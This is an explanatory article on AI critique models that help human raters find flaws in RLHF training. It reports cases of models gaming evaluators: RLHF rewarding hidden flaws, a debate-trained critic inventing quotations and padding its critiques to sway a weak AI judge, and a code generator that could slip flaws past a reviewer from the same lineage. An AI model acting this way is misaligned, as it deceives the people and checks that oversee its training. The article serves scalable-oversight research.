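# Critique models that assist human raters, and the influence they may bring back into human verdicts

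## Why human raters are given AI-written critiques

Companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, pay contractors to rate their models' answers and then train the models on those ratings. These raters miss many errors, so developers build critique models, or critics, to help them. A critic is an AI model that reads a question and the answer from the model being rated (the answering model), then writes comments on what is wrong with the answer. A comment that points out one or more specific flaws is called a critique. Critiques show the rater possible errors, but the rater still gives the verdict.

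### How ratings train a model

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers started from GPT-3, a model trained to predict the next piece of text on web pages. They hired 40 contractors to write good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The model then gave several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much a rater would like the answer. Finally, the answering model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them in place of human raters, and a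 reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the answering model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

It worked well enough that the contractors preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

The weak point is easiest to see in how a reward model turns comparisons into scores. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, the usual formula is

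P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose answer A is short and confident but has a bug, while answer B is correct but longer and clumsier. Raters who notice the bug choose B. If they overlook it and choose A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the reward model fits their choices best by scoring A about one point above B, and training then pushes the answering model towards answers like A. The raters chose A for its style, but the bug is rewarded too because they didn't mark A down for it.

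Raters' random mistakes do limited harm because they mostly average out over thousands of comparisons, but flaws that raters repeatedly overlook do not average out. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) warned of answers that look good to people but contain errors they "systematically fail to notice". The research behind that announcement, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), says RLHF gives the model an incentive to "give outputs humans don't find flaws in". The model can satisfy that incentive with answers whose flaws stay hidden as well as with answers that have none.

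It is much less certain how often models learn to hide flaws this way. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge answers from a model before and after RLHF, with three minutes for a question about a long story, ten for a program, and no AI help. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. But *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) examined the code and found that the story task had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough to pick the right answer. The reward model had seen no story at all. With full stories, a newer model and a few other repairs, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in training and the effect disappeared. The rerun covered only one of the three set-ups and used no human judges, and the post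 accepts that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original experiment is therefore poor evidence of how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

A second worry is that models improve faster than human raters do. As ChatGPT became more accurate, its remaining mistakes became subtler and the comparisons used in RLHF became harder for raters to make, according to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024).

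### A folder that is not the safe folder

OpenAI's response was CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family trained largely on code into which contractors had planted bugs (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The critic reads a question and its answer and writes a critique in a fixed plain-text format, with quotes from the answer and a comment attached to each quote. When raters worked with the critic's help, its critique was already in their form when they opened the task. They could keep, edit or delete each comment and add their own, and they commonly deleted some.

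In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 was asked for a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the folder "/safedir". Its answer converts the path to absolute form and raises an error if that text doesn't start with "/safedir".

This looks right but is unsafe, because the test compares characters without checking where the folder's name ends. The path "/safedir_other/x" begins with "/safedir", so it passes, and the function opens a file in a different folder. A rater who tried the obvious attack, "/safedir/../etc/passwd", where the two dots mean "go up one folder", would be reassured. The conversion turns that path into "/etc/passwd", which does not start with "/safedir", so the function refuses it.

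CriticGPT attached a comment to the line with the test. The comment says the test is insecure and can be bypassed with similarly named folders or with symlinks, which are file-system entries that redirect to another location. It recommends Python's os.path.commonpath, which finds the longest folder path two locations share. The only folder shared by "/safedir_other/x" and "/safedir" is the root, "/", so a test built on this function would reject the file.

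A useful critique looks much like this one. It identifies the line and describes a way to break it, which a rater can try in under a minute. But the function it recommends also works on the text of the path, so a symlink inside "/safedir" that points outside it would still get through unless the programmer resolved links first. The critique also contains weaker comments, such as an objection that the code opens files only for reading, although the task never mentioned writing. McAleese and colleagues note that the critic overstated the severity of the issues other than the path test.

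Critics are not confined to code. Saunders and colleagues had trained theirs two years earlier on summaries. In one of their examples the answer described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. (The king was Minecraft Steve.)

### Checking a flaw and finding one

To find the path flaw alone, a rater has to imagine a folder that neither the question nor the answer mentions, but checking it only requires following one given path through one line of code. The method depends on it being easier to judge a flaw that someone has pointed out than to find it.

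The idea comes from two 2018 proposals. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) observed in *AI safety via debate* that an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to detect. They proposed training AI systems to point out flaws in each other's answers before a human judge, claiming that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, in which each trained model helps people evaluate the next, more capable one.

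Leike and colleagues supported the assumption with an analogy from computer science. For problems in the class NP, computers can check a proposed solution quickly, and most experts believe that finding one can take far longer. The analogy offers limited support, because NP by definition includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. For other tasks, checking an answer can be harder than producing one. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will. Saunders and colleagues list the same limitation for critique models. In their example, judging a critique of a proposal to solve climate change may require answering economic questions as hard as the original one.

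*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) provides direct human evidence on this assumption. In the study, 32 graduates worked on multiple-choice exam questions at three levels. At the first level, they answered the questions themselves. At the second, they read two other people's worked answers before choosing, and at the third they also read two second-level judgements. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% to 91%, with about 15 minutes per question at every level. Pooled effort does not explain all of the gain, since a majority vote of five independent answers reached only 82%.

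This supports the view that judging prepared material is easier than starting from nothing, but it is a loose test of critics. The participants read complete solutions and judgements, whereas a critique points out flaws, and each level had more material to work from. When the researchers replaced the human material with output from an AI model that beat the participants at harder mathematics, people scored 44% alone and 69% after reading two of the model's answers. Two further layers of AI-written judgement took them to 70% and then 66%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the first layer. With 64 questions per task, one question is worth about 1.6 points, so the last two scores are three questions apart.

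### What a critic can do to a verdict

Two measures describe how good a critic is. Recall is the share of real flaws that it finds, and precision is the share of its reported flaws that are real. If a program has four bugs and a critic reports five problems, three of them real, the critic's recall is three out of four and its precision is three out of five. Critics with higher recall tend to have lower precision, because a longer list of problems is more likely to include the real bug but also more likely to include a spurious one.

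Precision is easier to measure than recall. Anyone with enough time can work out a critique's precision by checking each comment. Measuring recall requires knowing how many flaws the answer has, which nobody knows for an ordinary answer, so researchers have people plant flaws in answers. Recall can also be measured for raters, and it can be low. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, people working without help found the flaw that another person had deliberately hidden in a summary only 27% of the time.

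Raters face the same asymmetry. Suppose a rater is judging the "/safedir" function. If the critic points to the path test, the rater can try "/safedir_other/x", see the function fail and lower the rating. If the critic raises a false alarm (a reported flaw that is not real), such as a claim that "/safedir/../etc/passwd" gets through, the rater can test that too and dismiss it. Although raters can test these claims, they do not always catch the false ones, and OpenAI concedes that its trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing invented problems.

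The critic may instead comment on the read-only mode and the error messages but not mention the flaw in the path test. The rater then sees what they would see if the test were sound, and after dealing with two small complaints, may reasonably feel that the code has been reviewed. Unlike the other ways a critic can affect a verdict, leaving out a real flaw gives the rater nothing to check.

A critic's omissions matter more if they are related to the answering model's mistakes, and they may be related when the two models share a base model, training data, developer or raters. All the versions of CriticGPT and ChatGPT that McAleese and colleagues used started from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a partly trained model, and raters from one pool of contractors worked on both. In the summary study by Saunders and colleagues, one model wrote both the answers and the critiques. They trained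 it on both tasks together because they expected the critic to be able to recognise any mistake that the answering side could recognise. Leike and colleagues had already written in 2018 that the assisting model and the model under training might be copies of each other, but they left open whether the mistakes of one would grow into larger mistakes in the next.

A critic related to the answering model might help, because a critic at least as capable as that model can follow what it did. But the two might also make the same mistakes, and the critic would then miss the flaws the answering model is prone to. McAleese and colleagues saw a version of this risk in training, where critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and new biases that are consistent could make the trained model worse. A rater with a critic catches errors that would otherwise have earned reward, but it is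 an open question whether a critic from the same lineage as the answering model also gives that lineage a new way to influence the human verdicts meant to correct it.

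## How a critic is trained

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained one model to write both summaries and critiques. They trained it on six tasks, all related to summarising one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story.

| Task | The model receives | The model returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | a question | a summary |
| Detect flaws | a question and an answer | yes or no |
| Criticise | a question and an answer | a critique |
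| Judge a critique | a question, an answer and a critique | yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? |
| Revise with a critique | a question, an answer and a critique | a new answer |
| Revise without one | a question and an answer | a new answer |

People did each task by hand, and the researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples) to reproduce what those people had written, without using a reward or a reward model. The work went in rounds because most of the tasks need model output as input. People first wrote summaries, and the researchers trained a model on those alone. People then judged whether that model's summaries had flaws, and wrote critiques and improved versions. Once a model could write critiques, people judged those too. After each round, the researchers trained a model on all the examples they had so far.

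The two yes-or-no tasks were also useful after training, because the probability that the model gives to "yes" works as a score. The model always produces a critique when asked, even of a perfect summary, so the flaw score can be used to decide whether to ask for one, and the helpfulness score to decide which critiques to show. In the experiments with raters, the model wrote eight critiques of each summary, and raters saw them sorted by helpfulness score, with the score alongside.

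The reason for training all this into one model is that any information it can use when writing an answer is also available when it writes a critique. If the two were separate models and the answering model were more capable, it could make mistakes that the critic lacks the knowledge to spot. A single model can still make mistakes it is able to recognise, because it has to get everything right as it writes a summary word by word, but only has to find one fault when it critiques a finished summary.

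This argument only covers mistakes the model has the information to recognise. If it has learned the wrong date for a battle, it will put that date in the summary and probably won't flag it in the critique. A model can also recognise a flaw and still leave it out of the critique.

The model learns by imitation to write the critiques its human teachers would have written, so it gets no example of a flaw that they all missed. People found its critiques helpful substantially less often than human ones. The teachers came from the same pool as the raters it later assisted, and Saunders and colleagues describe this as a way to make that pool more careful.

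### Planted bugs

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT with RLHF instead of imitation. For much of the data, they had contractors first insert errors into the answers, a step they called tampering.

In the paper's example, ChatGPT has written a Python function that makes a list of n empty lists. The contractor replaces the line that builds n separate lists with a shorter one that repeats a single list n times. The output still looks right when printed, but adding an item to one list now adds it to all of them. The contractor then describes the bug as if they had caught it in code review.

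The contractor then checks that the bug is hard enough by running a current critic on the damaged code three times. If the critic catches the bug every time, the contractor should plant a trickier one. The team did not strictly enforce this rule, but it still made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the critics and the researchers. The team changed the critic used in this test twice during the project, so many of the bugs target weaknesses of ChatGPT and many others target weaknesses of an early CriticGPT.

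The same contractor then compares four critiques of the damaged code. Models wrote three, and the fourth consists of the contractor's own bug descriptions. For each critique the contractor answers a set of questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

- Did it point out the planted bug?
- Did it miss any other clear and severe problem?
- Does it contain a nitpick?
- Does it contain a made-up problem?
- How concise is it?
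- How good is it overall, compared with the others?

Contractors tended to overrate their own critiques, as independent re-rating showed, though occasionally they preferred a model's.

A reward model then learns to predict the overall ranking, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly. Catching the planted bug affects the critic's reward only indirectly, because the person doing the ranking planted the bug and knows it is there. When the critic is used, a separate search picks among many sampled critiques and controls their length.

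Planting bugs is expensive, but it makes critiques easier to compare. Suppose a contractor has to rank two critiques of an ordinary program, one reporting an obscure memory leak and the other complaining about variable names. If the contractor can't tell whether the leak exists, they will probably go by how the critiques read. They may also fail to notice a serious bug that both critiques missed. Many ordinary answers contain no serious bug, which makes the comparison nearly worthless for training. With a planted bug, the contractor knows in advance of at least one real bug that a critique should catch. On low-rated ChatGPT answers with no reference bug, two contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, and they agreed significantly more when the answer had a planted bug with a description. They also agreed more about whether a critique had caught the reference bug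 than about whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick.

McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without any planted-bug data. These critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, which the researchers attribute to noisier rankings. GPT-4 replaced the human judges in that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the paper's main results. The researchers write that the large majority of the training data came from answers with planted bugs, but the token counts in the paper's appendix imply about 7,300 such answers and 5,700 unmodified ones.

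The drawback is that planted bugs differ from the bugs models make. Those in the paper were more severe than the natural ones and harder for people to spot, partly because the natural set contained only bugs that a rater had already caught. The critic also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Contractors tend to plant bugs that they can insert in one place and explain in a comment. McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs spread over many lines, which are harder to plant and describe.

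They suggested that models could plant the bugs instead, which might make the bugs more like real model errors. Researchers have since used this method to train models that fix code, but not to train critics. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) rewards a bug-planting agent most for bugs that the fixing agent solves rarely but at least sometimes. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) has the fixer try each bug several times. The planter earns 1 if the share of successful repairs falls in a middle band, and loses reward if all attempts succeed or all fail. This is a numerical version of the one-in-three rule, but it also limits how hard a bug can be, which the contractors' rule did not.

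### What earns the reward

Much of the critic training published in 2025 and 2026 uses no human rankings. These critics earn reward when a checkable result is correct, and most of them assist another model rather than a human rater.

A critic trained on contractors' rankings learns to write critiques that contractors rank highly. McAleese and colleagues told contractors to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques, but the planted bug was the only error they knew to be real. They had to check every other claim or take it on trust. Contractors will often accept a comment that sounds expert and would take an hour to refute, so this reward may favour persuasive critiques over correct ones. It can also penalise correct comments that are hard to check. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's later code reviewer, Trębacz, one of the builders of CriticGPT,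 described several occasions of thinking a comment on old code was wrong, then finding after an hour's work that it was right. Training on a thumbs-down given in the first minute would have taught the reviewer to stop making such comments.

The best evidence that critics learn to persuade comes from an experiment with no human raters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained one model both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker AI model, kept fixed during training, judged each solution by voting eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was the share that rejected it. In early runs, the judge's bias towards long text led the critic to write longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem.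 Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer stopped this. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and holding its replies under fifty words, the critic made up quotations, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question and put its claims in capitals, and the judge was easily swayed. One version of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but after training the critic attacked them just as it did under the other version.

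That reward is harsher than a ranking by raters. A contractor can rank a critique first for reporting only one real bug, whereas DeepMind's critic earned nothing when the judge accepted a sound solution. The researchers also tried rewarding a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong, but the critic improved slowly. When they rewarded it only for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so accurately. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too noisy to learn from. If so, a critic that learns from a judge's reactions is limited by what the judge can be persuaded of, even when it is rewarded for correct verdicts.

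Planted flaws can also be used to reward a critic without a judge. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) starts from 974 short Python exercises and automatically makes one-place changes to their solutions, such as swapping a comparison or shifting a range by one. It keeps a change only if the program then fails a test that the original passes, which leaves 7,358 bugs. The model either declares a program correct, which always earns 0.3, or gives an input that it claims makes the program fail. A valid counterexample earns a larger reward, r, and an invalid one earns nothing.

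The size of r decides how readily the model reports a bug. If c is the model's confidence that there is a bug, and v is the chance that its counterexample works when there is one, reporting a bug pays better than the sure 0.3 whenever

c × v × r > 0.3

One of the base models in the study gave valid counterexamples 61% of the time. With v at 0.61, and r set at 1 for illustration, the model should report a bug once it is 49% confident. At r = 2, the threshold drops to 25%, so training would favour bug reports that are wrong up to three times in four. Persuasive wording can't affect the check, but the developer still chooses how many false alarms to accept for each bug caught. The method also only works for flaws that a program can demonstrate.

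Another approach rewards the critic for reaching the right verdict. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic to find the first wrong step in a step-by-step mathematics solution, or to declare that there is none. Qwen2.5-72B, Alibaba's large open model, criticised each step of a solution, criticised its own first critique, and merged the two. Yang and colleagues kept the merged critique only when the second verdict matched human labels on every step, which left about 4,500 critiques. They fine-tuned a model a tenth of the size on these, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the right final verdict and 0 otherwise. On an F1 score that combines accuracy on correct and on flawed solutions, the small model rose from 34.1 to 54.1 after fine-tuning and 67.1 after reinforcement learning, against 58.2 for GPT-4o. Most of the gain came without human ratings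 of the critiques.

A right verdict doesn't guarantee a sound critique, however. A model is unlikely to name the wrong step in a mathematical solution by luck, but it can pick the better of two answers half the time by guessing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) found that strong models asked to criticise two answers and then choose one gave flawed critiques in 20–30% of the cases where they chose correctly. The paper counted a critique as flawed if it did not match what human critics had written, so a valid point that no human had made would count against the model.

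Wang and colleagues therefore added a reward for making the same main points as a human critique. In a test on 49 examples, GPT-5 mini judged whether a critique was sound with 49% accuracy when it saw only the critique, and 86% when it compared the critique's main points with a human's. The reference bug had much the same effect on CriticGPT's contractors. Wang and colleagues decided against rewarding recall alone because it tended to produce reward hacking, since the easiest way to cover every human point is to complain about everything. *Enhancing Generative Reward Modeling with Critiques from Humans* (2026) also compares model critiques with human ones, after splitting each model critique into single claims. It keeps vague praise and repetitions so that padding can be detected.

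The last kind of reward depends on whether the critique leads to a better answer. The answering model revises its answer after reading the critique, and the critic is rewarded if the revision is better. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) uses preferences between revised answers and never rates the critique itself, so nobody has to judge an obscure claim. But Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that critics trained only this way judged answers badly. When they rewarded a correct revision, or an improvement on the first answer, the critic became too cautious, and right answers stayed right but few wrong ones got fixed. When they gave a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer right and only 0.2 for leaving a right one right, the critic became too aggressive and spoiled more good answers. In each case the critic got better at recognising either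 correct or incorrect answers and worse at recognising the other kind. Their remedy was to reward only the critic's verdict on the answer at first, then the verdict and the revision together. *RefCritic* (2025) also combines the two.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes on-policy critique distillation, which uses revisions to select critiques but does not train the critic on them. A small model criticises a larger model's answers, and the larger model revises them. The researchers keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a relevance check. They then train the larger model to behave without the critique as it does with it. The relevance check is needed because a revision can be correct whatever the critique said, and the paper's figures suggest that this happens often. On a test of instruction-following, the larger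 model got at least one of 16 attempts right on 78% of prompts without critiques and 91% with them. The figure was still 88% with critiques that the researchers had picked, where they could, for having turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so much of the gain may simply come from a second try. The gains from training were also modest. On 121 held-out science questions, average accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after the best of ten epochs (passes through the training data), but fell back to 39.3% by the last.

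This reward is a problem for training critics that assist people. Jin and colleagues say that the critic need not find the error, and that a hint to check a boundary case can be enough. Such a hint may help a capable model, but it is not a critique in the strict sense, because it names no flaw for a rater to check.

The successor to CriticGPT uses more than one of these signals. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), the blog post that accompanies the talk, describes a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its GPT-5-Codex coding model. The reviewer can read the whole code repository and run code, and its training favours precision over recall. OpenAI keeps it separate from the automated checks that reward the coding model during training. False alarms matter less in those checks, which also have information about the task that a reviewer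 of real-world code lacks. Using one verifier for both purposes could also teach the coding model to write overcautious or stylised code to satisfy the verifier. In deployment, developers change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and Trębacz described such reactions as extra training signals.

### Where the lineage enters

A critic can inherit something from the answering model's lineage at nearly every step of its training. CriticGPT's training has at least four points where this can happen.

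- The starting weights. The checkpoint that CriticGPT and ChatGPT shared was also the starting point for both of their reward models.
- The reward model's data. It learned from all the critique comparisons and from as much ChatGPT rating data as the computing budget allowed, so what made a ChatGPT answer score well also affected what made a critique score well.
- The contractors. One pool rated ChatGPT's answers, planted the bugs, ranked the critiques and later worked with the critic's help. If the people in that pool tend not to see some type of flaw, ChatGPT loses no reward for it, nobody plants it, and a critique that reports it may look like a false alarm.
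- The training examples. The questions and original answers came from ChatGPT's own training pipeline, and a model from the same family decided which planted bugs were hard enough. This last influence may be useful, since it directs training towards bugs that the family misses.

Newer methods that use less human labour add other influences. In DeepCritic, Qwen models wrote the seed critiques and, in one version, the solutions and labels too. To find the first wrong step in a solution, Yang and colleagues cut it off after each step and had a Qwen model finish it several times. They marked a step as the first error if every attempt from that step and later ones failed, while most attempts from each earlier step succeeded. The labels would therefore miss real mistakes that Qwen routinely corrects. The critic trained on them scored 63.5 on the benchmarks, not far below the 67.1 of the version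 with human labels, but the scores don't show which errors it misses as a result.

OpenAI's code generator and code reviewer are the same model given different tasks, as in 2022. Trębacz warned of a risk that the model will, by default, get past the reviewer by writing code with flaws the reviewer tends to miss. There are practical reasons to accept that risk. Kenton and colleagues, who also used one model for both roles, point out that separate weights would double the memory needed. In preliminary runs, they tried outside critics that did not train alongside the solver, and these did no better than having no critic.

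## How many more flaws raters find with critiques

The simplest test of a critic is to count the flaws people report with and without its help. Someone then has to decide which reported flaws are real. In OpenAI's two experiments with raters, on summaries in 2022 and on code in 2024, different people made that decision for different measures.

| What the researchers measured | Who decided |
| --- | --- |
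| How many flaws a rater listed in a summary (Saunders and colleagues) | the rater |
| Whether that list covered the planted flaw | the person who planted it |
| Whether a critique of a program caught a known bug (McAleese and colleagues) | another contractor, who had a description of the bug |
| Whether a critique left out any clear and severe problem | another contractor, from their own reading |
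| Which critique was better overall | another contractor |
| Whether a rater picked the working program out of two | a set of automatic tests |

The critics did well on most of these measures but not on the last, the only one that does not depend on a person's judgement.

### Summaries with a planted flaw

Saunders and colleagues gave raters a passage of very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, a question about it and a summary that answered the question. The raters were asked to list as many different flaws in the summary as they could. Each question had three summaries. A model wrote one, and a person wrote the other two, one honest and one meant to mislead. Half the raters worked alone. The others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could copy into their own list with a click and edit. For each question, six raters who had never seen the passage each took one of the six conditions,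 with no time limit. They also rated the summary from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect.

Raters with the model's help listed about 50% more flaws, and the increase held for all three kinds of summary. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the summaries that the model had written, compared with 54% for raters working alone, and the average mark for these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9. They took slightly longer, but only because they had more to write. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and most were omissions, but raters also reported more major and critical flaws and more factual errors.

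Most of the critiques that assisted raters submitted came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of the ones they copied. They copied about as many critiques as unassisted raters found by themselves. If their total was about 50% higher, assisted raters wrote only about half as many critiques of their own as unassisted raters did. Some of that drop is harmless, since raters don't need to write out a flaw the model has already shown them. But they may also have looked less hard, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

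Showing raters more critiques led them to list more flaws. In an earlier trial, raters listed 0.74 flaws per summary without critiques, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, taking about six minutes each time.

None of this proves that the raters judged better, because someone who believes bad critiques will also submit a longer list and give a lower mark. The misleading summaries were meant to address this. Their writers had to include a severe flaw that was obvious once seen but took a long time to find. They then wrote the critique a careful reader should make, and later checked whether the other raters' lists contained it.

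Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% of the time without it. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the gap is roughly two and a half times its own standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance. The writers also judged the remaining critiques, accepting 71% of those from assisted raters and 73% of those from unassisted raters, so help did not noticeably lower the quality of the lists. Because assisted raters' lists were longer, valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. Invalid ones must have risen too, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

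This is the best evidence that critiques help people find real flaws, but it has limits. Even with help, raters missed the planted flaw more often than they found it. Valid critiques that made a new point rose from 0.18 to 0.24 per summary, but that increase is within the margin of error, so the clear gain is on the flaws that the writers planted. The writers also came from the same pool as the raters, and the researchers assumed that each writer's critique was correct. For the ordinary model-written summaries, where the mark dropped from 5.6 to 4.9, nobody knows which mark was closer to the truth.

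### Code

The raters in the CriticGPT study had a harder job and much more time. McAleese and colleagues used contractors who reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code, look things up and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%. Some wrote their critiques from scratch, while others started from the critic's draft. Other contractors then compared four critiques of the same program without knowing who or what wrote each one, and nobody scored their own work.

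The programs came in two sets, one with planted bugs and one with natural bugs that earlier raters had caught in ChatGPT's answers. The natural set therefore contains none of the bugs those raters missed, which are the kind a critic is meant to catch.

The critic working alone caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors working alone, and so did plain ChatGPT when asked for a critique. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. After reading the human critiques, McAleese and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to people making fewer comments, then to missing knowledge (of a particular Python library, for instance), and then to the difficulty of some bugs. They add that some people could surely beat the critic. Their contractors were a fair sample of the people who do the rating, so the comparison is the relevant one for RLHF.

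Contractors who worked with the critic wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors alone, on both sets of bugs. But their critiques were no more comprehensive than the critic's own. The contractors mostly helped by removing false alarms and nitpicks.

The way the contractors used the draft probably explains this. They commonly kept a comment unchanged or deleted it. They edited comments less often and rarely added new ones. Suppose that the critic finds a share *c* of the real bugs, that a person working alone finds a share *h*, and that the two search independently. A team that pooled everything would find

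1 − (1 − c)(1 − h)

Suppose, with made-up values, that the critic has a 0.8 chance of finding a flaw and the person has a 0.4 chance. If they search independently, the team should reach 0.88. If the team stays at 0.8, the person is adding nothing, either because they find only flaws the critic has already listed or because they stop searching once there is a draft to check. A contractor who mostly keeps or deletes the critic's points can make the list more accurate, but the assisted critique will usually still miss any flaw the critic left out.

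### The two figures of 63%

The best-known number from this work appears in two versions. In their abstract, McAleese and colleagues write that contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with natural bugs. In its announcement, OpenAI gives 63% as the rate at which trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's. It looks as if one of them is a mistake, but both are right. The paper's appendix lists the results on natural bugs:

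| Comparison | Share preferring the one named first | 69% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1 |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8 |
| Person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8 |

The two rates round to the same number by coincidence.

The last row is the source of OpenAI's headline claim that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". Outperforming here means that another contractor preferred the critique, and chance would give 50%. The critic alone did about as well against an unassisted person as the team did. McAleese and colleagues don't report a direct match between the team and the critic, but this indirect comparison is no evidence that other contractors thought the person improved the critic's work.

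### A code review experiment that found no gain

The results were less encouraging in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), where developers reviewed code that contained planted issues. Those who started from an automated review reported more issues than those who worked by hand, but they did not find more of the planted ones. ChatGPT itself had missed some of the severe planted issues. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a paper on code review agents, appears to summarise the same experiment. It reports that expert developers found more low-severity issues with the automated review but no more high-severity ones, and that they saved no time and felt no more confident.

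This conflicts with the summary experiment, where help raised the share of planted flaws found. One possible reason is that the summary critic was trained on human critiques of the same task, while the code reviewers had a general chatbot. Another is that experienced developers have less to gain. Neither study tested these explanations. The developers' results do fit the pattern of people working through the list they get and adding little to it. As a remedy, the 2024 paper suggests showing reviewers the automated review only after they have submitted their own comments.

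### Answers that a first rater had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also used the critic to look for mistakes in old ratings. They took a large share of the ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called flawless, most of which were not code, and had the critic critique each one. If a critique listed a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique on screen. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor said the critique identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication, second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

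The two percentages come from different groups of answers, so they do not show that critiques quadruple the number of mistakes people notice. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had already reported a problem, while the 6% appears to cover flawless answers in general. If the critic reported a problem in a share *f* of the flawless answers, the assisted reviewers marked down 0.24 × *f* of all the flawless answers. The comparison of 24% with 6% is fair if the critic reported a problem in every answer, so that *f* is 1. If it did so in a quarter of them, the assisted reviewers marked down 0.24 × 0.25 = 6% of the total, the same as the unassisted ones, and the critiques might have added nothing to what a second rater would have found in those answers anyway.

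McAleese and colleagues do not report *f*, so the critique's effect on the reviewer could be anywhere from none to large. Giving the same answers to other raters without the critique would test this cleanly. The reviewers who accepted the 24% had also just read an argument against the answer, and nobody independent confirmed that they were right.

The critic is still useful even if it only selects answers for further review. When reviewers received the answers whose critiques scored highest on the critic's reward model, they were more likely to catch a problem and encountered fewer false alarms.

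### Do raters choose better?

RLHF learns from raters' choices between answers, so a critic ultimately needs to help raters choose correctly more often. OpenAI's researchers tested this in both projects and found no clear gain from the model's critiques.

Saunders and colleagues first had raters compare summaries with and without critiques, using the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the right answer. Raters agreed with the panel significantly more often when they had critiques written by people, but critiques written by the model brought only a small improvement that was within the noise. The researchers switched to counting flaws because this set-up needed much more rating work to show an effect. A panel of unassisted people is also an awkward standard for judging critiques, because if a critique reveals a flaw that all five panellists missed, the assisted rater who acts on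 it counts as wrong.

McAleese and colleagues had a better standard. They took difficult competition programming problems and paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to say which was which, without running the code, and some of them saw the critic's comments on both. The comments helped slightly, but not significantly, even on the hardest problems, where people did worst. The researchers suspect this is because they sampled ChatGPT many times to get a working solution but gave the critic only one attempt per solution. The critic was also an early version, without the search that the team later used to pick among many critiques. A current critic might do a lot better, and one that could run the code would have an easier job still.

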